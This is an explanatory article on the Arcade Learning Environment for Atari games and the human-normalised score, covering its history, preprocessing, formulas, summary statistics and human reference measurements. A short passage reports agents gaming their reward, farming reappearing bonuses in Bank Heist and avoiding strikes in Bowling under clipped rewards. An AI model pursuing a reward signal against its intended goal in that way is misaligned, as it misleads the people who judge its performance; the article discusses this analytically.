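# The Arcade Learning Environment and the human-normalised score

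## What the Arcade Learning Environment is and how it came about

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software that lets computer programs play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, and records their scores. A group at the University of Alberta in Canada released it in 2012, and it has become one of the standard tests in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns by trial and error. Researchers usually report results as human-normalised scores, which set random button-pressing at 0% and a reference human player at 100% in each game. Programs have exceeded 100% in many games since 2015, often by a wide margin, and papers commonly describe such results as superhuman. How strong a claim that is depends partly on the human reference and partly on the platform: what a program sees, how often it acts, what it learns to maximise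 and which games it plays.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards instead of being shown the right moves. It observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its choices to increase the total reward. On the Atari, an action is a position of the joystick and button, and a reward is a change in the points. An episode is one play of a game, from reset to game over or a time limit. Most agents learn to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number slightly below 1, so that points now count for more than points later. The score in a results table is the plain sum of the rewards over the episode. Researchers therefore grade most agents on a different quantity from the one the agents learn to maximise. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement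 Learning Research*, thinks this mismatch deserves more attention than it gets.

### The console and the emulator

The Atari 2600 had limited hardware even for its day. The ALE grew out of Naddaf's (2010) master's thesis, *Game-Independent AI Agents for Playing Atari 2600 Console Games*, which lists a 1.19 megahertz processor, 128 bytes of working memory and a picture of 160 by 210 pixels. The console shows 60 pictures, or frames, a second. Its joystick has one button and nine positions (eight directions and the centre). Each position can be used with or without the button, which makes 18 possible actions.

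The console's limits made it attractive. Its graphics are flat and simple, its list of actions is short, and a modern computer can emulate it much faster than the original ran. Naddaf reached 2,000 frames a second, over 30 times the speed of the real machine. Atari shipped more than 25 million consoles, and the library has over 900 games, from shooters to board games.

The games are not trivial despite the small hardware. The 128 bytes of memory hold 1,024 bits, so they could in principle take 2¹⁰²⁴ different states, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a later review of how researchers were using the platform. No agent can visit them all and memorise the best action for each, so it has to generalise from situations it has met to new ones.

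### One step of play

The ALE sits between the agent and Stella, a free program that emulates the Atari. At each step, the agent chooses one of the 18 actions. The ALE passes the choice to Stella, Stella advances the game, and the ALE reads back the new screen as a grid of coloured pixels. It then reads the score from the emulated console's memory, subtracts the previous score, and gives the agent the difference as its reward. It also signals when the game ends.

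Naddaf had to find by hand where each game stored its score in memory. In games like Boxing, where the console controls an opponent, he subtracted the opponent's points from the player's.

The agent is guided only by points, which can lead it to do things a person would not call playing the game. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring the main goal. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports such a case in Bank Heist, where bonuses reappear when the player changes level and the agent settled into collecting them. A high score in that game is therefore evidence of a narrower skill than a reader might assume.

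Researchers put a layer of processing between the ALE and the agent, so hardly any agent plays the raw game frame by frame. Three parts of this layer matter for what follows.

With *frame skipping*, the agent chooses an action only every fourth frame or so, and the emulator repeats that action in between. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, who introduced the platform in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2013), repeated each action for five frames; most later work uses four, or 15 decisions a second. Advancing the emulator takes far less computation than choosing an action, so, as *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) explains, an agent that skips frames can play several times as many games in the same time. That paper introduced DQN (deep Q-network), the agent from the AI company DeepMind that made the ALE famous.

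*Frame stacking* gives the agent the last few frames together, because a single image of Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. To remove flicker, the processing also merges two successive frames into one. Atari programmers sometimes drew an object only on every other frame and relied on the slow fade of 1970s television screens to hide the gaps. At the usual settings of four skipped and four stacked frames, the agent's input covers about a quarter of a second. Unless the agent has some memory of its own, it cannot use anything that happened earlier and left no trace on the screen.

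The third part, *reward clipping*, changes what the agent is trying to do. Atari games count points on very different scales. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) reports top scores ranging from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. A learning program tuned for one of these games would work badly on the other. In 2013 DeepMind replaced every gain of points during training with +1 and every loss with −1, and left zeros alone, so that one set of learning parameters could serve all games. DeepMind acknowledged in the DQN paper that clipping prevents the agent from telling a large reward from a small one.

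The harm from reward clipping is most visible in Bowling. A game has ten rounds, with two balls in each, and a person tries to get as many strikes as possible. *FRESH* (2020) explains that the points for knocking down all the pins in one turn are added at the end of the next turn, together with that turn's points. Clipping reduces a combined reward of 30 points to 1, while ten separate one-point rewards still total 10. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* found that the agent learns to avoid strikes and spares because it gets more clipped reward by knocking down a few pins at a time. It therefore does badly on the unclipped score, which researchers use to evaluate it.

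*Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) names Centipede and Ms. Pac-Man, as well as Bowling, as games in which clipping is known to do harm. In Ms. Pac-Man, each further ghost eaten on the same power pellet earns a larger bonus, but clipping makes every ghost count the same. The paper's learning method uses unclipped rewards, and in Bowling it clearly outscored two other methods for coping with large rewards. Some of the difficulty of Bowling therefore comes from the training recipe, and low scores need not mean that the game is beyond a learning program.

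By 2013, Bellemare and colleagues had already used an alternative to clipping. They divided all rewards in a game by the first non-zero reward the agent received, assuming it was typical. Unlike clipping, this preserves the proportions between rewards, but it scales them badly if the first is unusually small or large. Both methods change only the rewards the agent learns from. A separate normalisation converts the final score into a percentage of human play.

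### From a thesis to a benchmark

In 2010, Naddaf criticised how researchers in the field tested their algorithms. They would show a new method on one or two familiar problems, such as Mountain-Car, a standard exercise in getting an underpowered car up a hill, and would often tune its parameters separately for each. A small gain on these problems gave little idea of how the method would do on others. He argued that an agent for a single Atari game could be fairly easy to build, but that it was hard to build one that could play many games without knowledge specific to any of them.

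So he designed and tuned his agents on four games, Asterix, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and reported results on others. He picked the test games only after the agents were finished. From Wikipedia's list of 595 Atari titles, he kept the 123 that had their own page, offered a single-player mode, were neither prototypes nor adult-themed, and ran in his software. He then drew 50 of those at random. He called the software the Atari 2600 Learning Environment, already abbreviated to ALE.

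He tried two kinds of agent. The learning agents estimated the value of each action as a weighted sum of simple features, taken from the screen or the console's memory, and adjusted the weights as they received rewards. The search agents did not learn, but relied on the emulator's ability to save and restore its state. They could try out a series of actions, rewind, and then play whatever had worked best. One version expanded every branch of possible actions and could look about 80 frames ahead in Seaquest. The other used UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which concentrates on promising branches. At each fork it follows the branch with the highest value of V + C√(ln N / n), where V is the average result of that branch so far, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the fork, and C is a constant that sets how much the search favours less-tried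 branches. This version could look up to 600 frames ahead in Seaquest.

Naddaf's baseline was an agent that only repeated the single most rewarding action. His best learning agent, which read the console's memory, did significantly better than this baseline in 74% of the test games, and the UCT agent did so in 88%. Even this simple baseline could do well. In River Raid, holding down the fire button always reached the second stage, which human players often fail to do on their first few tries.

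The thesis also contains an early claim of human-level play on the Atari, based on a comparison with Naddaf's own scores. Search agents beat him in four test games; in Centipede, for example, one averaged 6,530 points against his 1,876. The agents' episodes usually ended with the first lost life and never ran past 1,800 frames, or half a minute. The thesis openly presents this as an informal comparison with one person, but the comparison set a pattern that the field followed for years.

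Marc Bellemare, Naddaf, Joel Veness and Naddaf's supervisor Michael Bowling turned the software into a public benchmark. They posted their paper as a preprint in July 2012 and published it in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in June 2013. They wanted tasks that were varied enough to support a claim of generality and that resembled problems an agent might face in practice. They also wanted the tasks to have been made by someone independent, since researchers who build both the test and the program being tested can unintentionally fit one to the other. Commercial games meet this last criterion because their designers made them to entertain and challenge people, without knowing about the algorithms.

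The paper kept Naddaf's division, with five games for tuning (his four and Beam Rider) and 50 for testing. Learning agents beat simple baselines in 40 of the 55 games, and search agents beat both the learning agents and the baselines in 49. The search result is weak evidence about learning, because this kind of search needs a perfect copy of the game that it can run forward and rewind at will, and few problems outside a computer come with one. But it showed that most of the games allowed far better play than the learning methods of 2013 could manage, and a new benchmark needs that room for improvement. The paper also gave scores for a human beginner, a forerunner of the reference player used to calculate today's percentages.

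The Atari has no source of randomness, so the same actions from the same start always lead to the same result. An agent can therefore score well by memorising a sequence of actions. To address this problem, researchers have since added several forms of randomness to the test.

### How the field settled on 57 games and 26 games

Most full-length results now use a set of 57 games, a number the 2013 design did not specify. DeepMind's 2015 paper on DQN in *Nature* reported results on 49 games, follow-up work from the same company added eight, and other groups adopted the list so that they could compare their results with the published ones. Machado and colleagues used 60 games in 2017. The usual training length is 200 million frames, which they say researchers use largely to allow comparison with DQN. At 60 frames a second, that is about 38 days of continuous play for each game.

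The set of 26 games comes from a shorter test that Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2020 to measure how quickly agents learn. Each agent gets only 100,000 decisions per game, which at four frames per decision is 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play. They chose games that existing learning agents could already play. This makes sense for a test of speed, since a game in which every agent scores nothing can't show which agents learn faster. Because of this selection, an average over the 26 games doesn't measure the same thing as an average over the 57. The shorter list omits Bowling, as well as Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent may need thousands of actions to score its first point.

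While the sets of games became fixed, researchers became less consistent about tuning on some games and testing on others. Machado and colleagues found that by 2017 some groups chose their settings on the entire suite and some tuned them for each game. They recommended returning to the split. Eight years later, Castro wrote that the split had become less common and that most papers tuned and reported on the same games. An agent's score on the 57 games therefore shows how well its makers could get it to play those games. It is weaker evidence of how the agent would do on an Atari game that nobody had tried it on, which was the original question.

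### The software since 2013

The Farama Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains open-source tools for reinforcement learning, now maintains the ALE. The current package, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues' *ale-py 0.12.1* (2026), was released on 16 August 2026 and lists Jesse Farebrother as the other maintainer. PyPI's *ale-py* page, from which most users install the software, lists more than 100 supported games, so the customary 57 are now only about half of those available. When it launched, the Farama Foundation argued that a benchmark needs a neutral maintainer more than ordinary open-source software does. Anyone can usually copy a neglected program and continue developing it, but competing copies of a benchmark would ruin comparisons, because everyone has to run exactly the same version.

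According to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026), a version from December 2017 added the alternative modes and difficulty levels that many cartridges offered, and one from September 2021 added 28 games and a standard Python interface. In February 2022, the maintainers changed two of that interface's defaults to match the practice of papers since DQN. They reduced the frame skip from five to four, and limited the list of actions from all 18 to only those that have an effect in the game being played. A researcher who ran a game with the default settings in January and again in March of that year was therefore running a different test the second time, although its name had not changed.

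The largest recent addition is the Continuous Arcade Learning Environment (CALE), which Farebrother and Castro (2024) presented with first results from Soft Actor-Critic, a learning algorithm for continuous control. In the standard ALE, an agent picks each action from a list, so algorithms that produce graded commands, which robots and many other machines need, could not play Atari. In CALE, the agent gives three numbers that determine how far to push the stick, in what direction, and whether to fire. The software converts the first two into horizontal and vertical positions and compares each with a threshold to decide which ordinary joystick events to send. The threshold sets the stick's sensitivity, and Castro reports that it affects how well agents play.

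Accounts differ on whether continuous actions work in paddle games. Pong and Breakout originally used a paddle, a dial that the player could turn by any amount, but the ALE had always reduced it to left, right or stay. According to the release notes, the 2024 change fixes this, and only paddle games can benefit. Castro, one of CALE's two authors, writes that it does not yet support paddles. The two accounts broadly agree on joystick games, where the agent's output is continuous but the game still receives one of the old 18 events. In May 2026 the maintainers corrected the conversion from output to event, because a push down and to the left had been triggering the wrong action.

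### Is a saturated benchmark still useful?

By the mid-2020s many researchers considered the ALE saturated, meaning that the best agents already score so high that further gains are hard to obtain and not very informative. Agents had passed the human reference even on the two-hour test. Castro, who works at Google DeepMind, defended the platform in October 2025. He writes that the ALE has perhaps outlived its usefulness if the aim is only to play Atari games well. But hardly anyone wants Atari-playing agents for their own sake. Researchers hope that methods developed on games will carry over to other problems, and for that they need to know why a method works and under what conditions, which a higher score does not show.

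Castro's evidence comes from experiments with DQN, an agent that researchers had been studying for a decade. On five games, changing only the number of skipped or stacked frames altered its performance considerably. So did switching between the full and reduced lists of actions, or between ending a training episode when the player loses a life and ending it only when the game is over. Of the four popular software packages he checked, two end episodes at the loss of a life by default and two do not. He also compared DQN with Rainbow, a 2018 agent that combines several improvements to DQN, and found that which of the two performed better could depend on the games selected.

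All this supports Castro's view that there is plenty left to learn with the ALE, since such basic settings of a ten-year-old agent still produce surprises. The ALE is also convenient for this work because so many people know the games and so many earlier results exist. Castro adds that the platform is easy to extend, and that its games remain free of the bias that arises when researchers design an environment around their own algorithms. This last argument seems weaker than it was in 2013, because researchers have since spent more than a decade adjusting their agents to the games. Machado and colleagues were already warning in 2017 that methods could overfit to a suite of 60 games.

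The same experiments also raise a problem for using the ALE as a measure of ability. The choice of games or a software default can change which of two agents scores higher, so a difference between two published averages may have little to do with the algorithms. Castro accepts this and wants researchers to rely less on averages. He asks them to state every setting, look at results game by game, and tune on one set of games and compare on another, much as Naddaf did with his sets of four and fifty games.

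## How the human-normalised score is calculated

A researcher cannot simply average an agent's raw scores across Atari games, because the games use such different scales. A game of Pong ends between −21 and 21, while scores in Chopper Command can reach 999,900, as Fan notes in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021). In an average of the two, going from losing every point in Pong to winning every point would count the same as gaining 42 points in Chopper Command, where random play earns about 800. Some games are also harder to learn than others, so scores would not be comparable even if every game used the same scale, as Bellemare and colleagues noted when they introduced the ALE.

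### The methods of 2013

Bellemare and colleagues proposed converting each score s into a normalised score z, using a low and a high reference score for the same game:

z = (s − min) / (max − min)

An agent's normalised score z is 0 if it only matches the low reference and 1 if it matches the high reference. Ideally, equal values of z in two games would mean that the agent plays both games equally well. How close z comes to this depends on how the references are chosen, and *The Arcade Learning Environment: An Evaluation Platform for General Agents* tests three ways of choosing them.

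The simplest normalisation uses only a program that presses buttons at random. The minimum is 0, and the maximum is the program's average score, ignoring any minus sign. This method fails when random play scores almost nothing. In Freeway, learning agents that scored 10 to 20 points got normalised scores in the thousands. The result also depends on the number from which a game starts counting. Random play in Pong averages −20.7, so a perfect score of 21 normalises to 21 / 20.7, or about 1. If the game added 21 to every score, random play would average 0.3 and a perfect game would score 42, which normalises to 140.

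Another method sets the scale by the range of scores from a set of simple agents. Bellemare and colleagues used 37 of them: the random program, 18 that each repeat one action, and 18 that each repeat one action 95% of the time and otherwise act at random. An agent with a normalised score above 1 has beaten all 37, which is a useful check that it has learned something. But in some games all the simple agents fail. In Zaxxon the best of them averaged 2 points, while one of the learning agents averaged 3,365. That gave the learning agent a normalised score of more than 1,000, and this one game made it look far better on average than its rivals.

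Scores can also be normalised to the range of the agents being compared, so that the worst gets 0 and the best gets 1. This prevents any one game from dominating the average, but it doesn't show how good the best agent is. In Venture, one agent got 1.0 although none scored anywhere near as well as a person.

A human player could provide that missing standard, and Bellemare and colleagues considered adding the scores of an expert and a beginner to their set of simple agents, but they had two reservations. People often play without trying to maximise their score, so their scores can understate their ability. People also bring knowledge that is hard to give to an agent. In *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's announcement of its DQN results, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) point out that a person playing Breakout for the first time already knows how to bounce a ball off a wall.

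### The formula of 2015

DeepMind used a human reference all the same. The formula that Kumaran and Hassabis give is the 2013 one, with random play as the low reference and a professional games tester as the high one:

HNS = (A − R) / (H − R)

Here HNS is the human-normalised score, A is the agent's average raw score in a game, R is the random reference and H is the human reference. Papers give the result as a fraction or a percentage, so 1.0 and 100% mean the same thing. DQN scored above 75% in more than half of its 49 games.

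Many later papers take R and H from a table in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which lists both for 57 games. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, uses this table for all its human-normalised scores. The examples below also use it.

| Game | Random reference | Human reference | Raw score | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
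| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 21 (the maximum) | 118% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 100 (the maximum) | 833% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400 | 1,383% |
| Chopper Command | 811 | 7,387.8 | 999,900 (the maximum) | 15,191% |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 206 | 0.3% |

In Breakout, the human scored 28.8 points more than random play. An agent that scores 400 points is 398.3 above random play, so its human-normalised score is 398.3 / 28.8 = 13.83, or 1,383%.

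A perfect game of Pong scores only 118%, because the human reference score is already close to the maximum. An agent that loses every point gets about −1%, since random play wins a point now and then. In Skiing, where all raw scores are negative, one agent in the same table did so much worse than random play that it got −22%.

Boxing also has a maximum score. According to the Farama Foundation's *Boxing* page, the opponent is knocked out once the player scores 100 points. The opponent's points count against the agent, so the agent's score can reach 100 only if the opponent never lands a punch. The human reference is 12.1, so the human-normalised score can reach about 833%.

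In Private Eye, by contrast, the human reference is about 2,800 times the random reference, so an agent can improve greatly on random play and still get a percentage close to zero. For example, the 206 points in the table are over eight times what random play earns.

These ceilings matter for any claim about how far an agent exceeds human play. No agent can get 200% in Pong, while an agent in Chopper Command can get 200% with less than 2% of the maximum score. Video Pinball's top reported score of 89 million would equal a human-normalised score of about 6.3 million percent. A very high percentage may therefore reflect a low human reference score and a game that allows almost unlimited points, as well as the agent's skill.

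### What the percentage preserves

The formula does solve the problem of arbitrary scales. Suppose a game multiplied all its points by a positive number a and then added b. The new score would be

(aA + b − aR − b) / (aH + b − aR − b) = a(A − R) / a(H − R) = (A − R) / (H − R),

which is the same as before. It makes no difference whether a game awards 1 point or 100 for the same feat, or whether it starts counting at 0 or at −21. The shifted version of Pong, in which a perfect game is worth 42, still gives 118%.

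This holds only if all the points change in the same proportion. In many games, later or harder feats are worth more, such as eating successive ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. Moving from 100% to 200% can then take much less additional skill than moving from 0% to 100%, or much more if difficulty rises faster than the points do. The formula measures only points, and their relation to skill depends on how each game's designers assigned them.

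For the same reason, equal percentages in two games don't necessarily mean equal skill. In the results published with the 57-game table, DQN scored slightly above the human in both Pong (114%) and Phoenix (119%). Its 19.5 points in Pong are nearly perfect, but its 8,485 points in Phoenix are far below the 70,324 that another agent scored in the same comparison.

The score that counts as 0% also differs between games. Random play earns nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, but in Video Pinball it earns 16,257 points, 92% of the human reference. An agent at 0% may therefore earn no points in one game and nearly as many as a person in another.

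### How much depends on the human reference

Differentiating the formula with respect to H shows how strongly a result depends on the human player:

∂HNS/∂H = −(A − R) / (H − R)²

The minus sign means that a higher human score lowers the agent's percentage. The effect grows with the agent's lead over random play, and it grows very quickly as H approaches R. For a perfect game of Boxing, the expression is −99.9 / 12², or about −0.69. Near the usual human reference score, each additional point for the human would therefore lower the agent's percentage by roughly 69 percentage points. For a perfect game of Pong, the drop would be about 3 percentage points.

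Dividing by HNS gives the relative change, −1 / (H − R) for each point added to H. The effect of an error in H therefore depends on its size relative to the gap between the human and random scores. In Video Pinball the gap is only 1,411 points. Raising the human reference by 1%, or 177 points, widens the gap by 12.5% and cuts every agent's percentage by about a ninth. In Private Eye, where the random score is negligible, the same 1% change cuts every percentage by about 1%.

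The corresponding expression for the random reference is (A − H) / (H − R)². It is positive for agents that beat the human and negative for those that score below the human, so a higher random reference raises scores above 100% and lowers scores below 100%. Errors in R are easier to avoid because a researcher can run the random program as often as necessary.

The human reference has changed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists the references from DeepMind's original DQN paper, and some differ considerably from those in the 57-game table. The random references in the examples below are the same in both sets.

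| Game | Raw score | Earlier human reference | Result | Later human reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 100 | 4.3 | 2,379% | 12.1 | 833% |
| Pong | 21 | 9.3 | 139% | 14.6 | 118% |
| Breakout | 400 | 31.8 | 1,323% | 30.5 | 1,383% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,500 | 15,693.4 | 40% | 6,951.6 | 93% |
| Enduro | 600 | 309.6 | 194% | 860.5 | 70% |

The earlier references accompany a test that allowed agents five minutes per episode, and the later ones a test that allowed 30, so they are not strictly interchangeable. But a reader who sees only a percentage cannot tell which set was used. In Boxing, the choice almost triples the normalised score for a perfect game. In Enduro, 600 points would count as nearly twice human level with one reference and well below it with the other. A claim of superhuman play in a single game can therefore depend on which set the researcher used for H.

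### When random play scores as well as the human

If H equals R, the formula divides by zero. H and R differ in every game in the two sets of references. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* also used a second test, in which each episode starts partway through a human expert's game and only the points scored after that count. This test gave new values for H and R, and the results for two games are hard to interpret.

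In Double Dunk, a basketball game, random play averaged −16.0 in this test and the human averaged −14.4. Because the gap is only 1.6, each raw point changes the normalised score by 62.5 percentage points. DQN scored −21.6, which is −350%. Double DQN, an improved agent, reached 600%. A version with better settings reached 981%, although its raw score of −0.3 means it still lost slightly more than it won.

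Video Pinball is stranger, because random play beat the human by 20,452 points to 15,641. The denominator is then negative, and any agent that does better than random play gets a negative percentage. Double DQN scored 148,884, which by the formula in the paper is about −2,670%. The paper's table has +2,670%. That figure requires a slightly different formula, which a paper on coping with large differences in rewards, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), later stated explicitly:

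HNS = (A − R) / |H − R|

The vertical bars mean the absolute value, which is the difference without its sign. Researchers still use this version. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) defines the score this way and adds that scores above 1.0 imply superhuman performance.

When the human scores higher than random play, as in all 57 games in the common table, both versions give the same result. When random play scores higher, the absolute value ensures that more points still mean a higher percentage, but 100% no longer corresponds to the human score. In the Video Pinball example, an agent needs 25,263 points to get 100%, and the human, with 15,641, gets −100%. Neither version gives a sensible comparison with human play in such a case, because a human score below that of random play is no evidence of skill at getting points.

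Video Pinball also shows how much departing from the formula can change a mean. In the usual test, DQN scored 196,760 there, which is 12,793% by the formula. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists 1,114% because it divides DQN's score by the human's without subtracting the random-play score from either. The paper reports a mean of 227.9% for DQN over the 57 games. If it had used the formula for Video Pinball, as it did for the other 56, the mean would be about 433%.

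### Using the formula to compare agents

Human-normalised scores can also exaggerate differences between agents. In Demon Attack, Double DQN scored 58,044 points and its successor, the duelling network, scored 60,813, about 5% more. Because both scores are about 30 times the human's, the duelling network leads by 152 percentage points on the human-normalised scale.

To avoid this, *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* measures improvement with another formula, where B is the score of the earlier agent, the baseline:

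(A − B) / (max(H, B) − R)

The denominator uses the human score or the baseline score, whichever is higher. In Demon Attack the baseline score is higher, and the improvement is 5%. Using the human score helps when both agents play poorly. If the baseline reaches 1% of human level and the new agent 2%, dividing by the baseline alone would make the new agent look twice as good. With the human score in the denominator, the improvement is 1%. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* uses the same formula alongside the ordinary human-normalised score.

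The reference can also be another agent. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports results for Gorila, a version of DQN that trains on many computers at once, on one scale that sets the human score to 100% and another that sets DQN's score to 100%. In Boxing, Gorila gets 2,257% on the human scale and 132% on the DQN scale. In Breakout, it gets 1,331% and 100%. The DQN scale is much more informative about what the additional computers achieved.

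In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) divide the difference between two agents' raw scores by H − R. The random score cancels out of the numerator because it is the same for both agents. Lu and colleagues used this measure to compare agents trained in the real games with agents trained entirely inside a neural network's imitation of them. In Pong, the STORM method scored 18.7 when trained in the real game and −21, the lowest possible score, when trained in the imitation. With the reference scores from the 57-game table, that is a drop of 112 percentage points, nearly the whole range that Pong allows.

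### Summarising many games in one number

A full set of results contains 57 percentages, and papers usually condense them into one or two numbers. The common summaries can give quite different impressions of the same agent. To see how, suppose an agent has played eight games and its human-normalised scores, from worst to best, are

0.02, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 3 and 14.

It is below the human reference in four games and above it in the other four.

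The *mean* is the sum divided by the number of games, 21.12 / 8 = 2.64. Two thirds of the total comes from the game with a score of 14. The mean of the other seven is 1.02, so the overall mean doesn't show that the agent is generally more than two and a half times as good as the human.

A single game can also inflate the mean score of real agents. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point to two agents with normalised scores above 50 in James Bond. They compared agents on 55 games, so a score of 50 in one game adds 0.91 to the mean. An agent with a normalised score of 0 in the other 54 games would still have a mean close to human level.

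The *median* is the middle score or, with an even number of games, the average of the two middle scores. In this example it is (0.9 + 1.1) / 2 = 1.0. A single very large score cannot distort the median, but it depends on only one or two games. The other scores can change considerably without affecting it, as long as they stay on the same side of the middle. The mean and median can therefore differ widely. DQN's mean over the 57 games is 227.9% and its median is 79.1%, so it averages more than twice the human level while scoring below 80% in at least half of the games.

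Fan also objects that researchers can raise the median by tuning an agent for the games where its scores are near the middle, without improving its best or worst results. He therefore recommends reporting the mean as well.

Agarwal and colleagues prefer the *interquartile mean* (IQM), which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. If the middle four of eight scores are 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, the IQM is 0.95. Because the IQM uses half of the scores, it changes less than the median when a researcher repeats an experiment, and very high scores do not distort it as they do the mean.

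Researchers train an agent several times on each game, and Agarwal and colleagues calculate the IQM over all these runs. With five runs on each of 26 games, for example, there are 130 scores, and the IQM is the mean of the middle 65. If the agent's results on a game vary widely, some of those runs may fall in the middle half and others outside it. To calculate the median, researchers usually average the runs for each game first and then take the median of those averages.

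The *capped mean* limits each score to a maximum of 1 before averaging. Fan defines the capped score as max{min{HNS, 1}, 0}, which also raises negative scores to 0. The eight scores become 0.02, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and four 1s, with a mean of 0.73. The capped mean is suited to checking whether an agent at least matches the human reference in every game, because it equals 1 only if the agent does so. It cannot show how far an agent exceeds the human, because scores of 1.1 and 14 both count as 1.

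The *optimality gap*, another measure from Agarwal and colleagues, is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually 1.0. A lower gap is better. In the example, the four lowest scores fall short by 0.98, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other four don't fall short, so the gap is 2.18 / 8 = 0.27. With a target of 1.0 and no negative scores, the gap equals 1 minus the capped mean.

With any cap, the order of the calculation matters. If an agent scores 0.5 in one run of a game and 1.5 in another, averaging the runs before applying a cap of 1.0 gives 1.0, while capping each run first gives 0.75. Without a cap, normalising before or after averaging a game's runs gives the same result.

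The table below shows how the five summaries respond to changes in the eight scores.

| Summary | Original scores | Best score rises from 14 to 28 | Three lowest scores fall to 0 | Lowest score rises from 0.02 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.64 | 4.39 | 2.53 | 2.70 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IQM | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Capped mean | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Optimality gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

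The mean changes most when the agent gets better at a game it had already mastered. It hardly falls when the agent fails completely in three games, and the median does not fall at all. The IQM falls after those failures, but it does not rise when the agent improves at its worst game, because that score stays in the lowest quarter. Only the capped mean and the optimality gap respond clearly to both the failures and the improvement, so they are better for judging whether an agent can play all the games. An agent with an IQM above 1.0, like the 1.10 that Derstroff and colleagues report for their best agent on 13 games, may still play some games very poorly.

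A graph can avoid some of these losses. In 2013 Bellemare and colleagues plotted the fraction of games in which an agent reaches each normalised score. For the eight invented scores, the curve would be at one half for a score of 1, one quarter for 2 and one eighth for 10. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a similar curve that counts individual runs instead of averages per game. If no score is negative, the area under the curve equals the mean.

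To compare two agents directly, "Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" also suggests the *probability of improvement*, the chance that a run of one agent beats a run of the other on a game picked at random. It doesn't measure the size of the improvement, so an agent that scores 1% higher in every run of every game gets the same result as one that scores twice as high.

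Which agent ranks higher can depend on how the scores are summarised. Fan gives the example of Agent57, a 2020 agent that beat the human reference in all 57 games. It has the highest possible capped score, but MuZero has a higher mean and median.

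## How the human reference scores were measured

Researchers who report human-normalised scores seldom measure people themselves. Most reuse human scores from 2013 to 2015, which come mainly from DeepMind. The players ranged from someone who had never played an Atari game to a professional games tester. Basic facts about who played are missing for the widely used 57-game table.

### A beginner and an expert in 2013

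When Bellemare and colleagues introduced the ALE, they included scores from a human player who had never played an Atari 2600 game. The paper gives this player's average score over five episodes for a selection of games. Bellemare and colleagues said they wanted to give readers some idea of how well their agents played, and were not trying to provide accurate or exhaustive human benchmarks.

The beginner averaged 620 points in Asterix, 156 in Seaquest, −2 in Boxing, 6,087 in H.E.R.O. and 820 in Zaxxon. In each of these games, at least one learning agent did better. In Asterix and Seaquest, so did programs that chose actions without looking at the screen. Repeating a single action throughout scored 650 in Asterix and 160 in Seaquest, and repeating one action 95% of the time scored 451 in Seaquest.

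Later the same year, DeepMind used a much stronger player for its first DQN paper, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The paper compares the agent with a human expert on seven games, using the expert's median score after about two hours of play on each. The expert's median was 28,010 in Seaquest, about 180 times the beginner's average, and −3 in Pong, a narrow loss to the console. DQN beat the expert in three of the seven games.

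### The games tester of 2015

The best documented human measurements come from *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), which compared DQN with a professional games tester on 49 games. The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 episodes of up to five minutes each. The average score over those episodes became the human reference for that game. The tester used the same emulator as the agents, running at the original 60 frames a second with the sound off, and could not pause, save or reload a game.

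This comes to at most three hours and 40 minutes per game, or about 180 hours for all 49. That is more than a month of full-time work for one person, which may help explain why other researchers have preferred to reuse the results.

Mnih and colleagues write that these conditions equated the sensory input of the tester and the agents. The conditions equalised the sound and the speed of the game, but the tester saw the full colour screen while DQN received grey images shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. DQN could also change its action 15 times a second, whereas they estimate that a person can press the fire button only about 10 times a second. But DQN, unlike the tester, was handicapped by having to take a random action 5% of the time during the test.

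DQN and the human tester differed most in how much they practised. DQN played each game for 38 days, roughly 450 times as long as the tester's two hours, although the tester had prior knowledge that DQN lacked.

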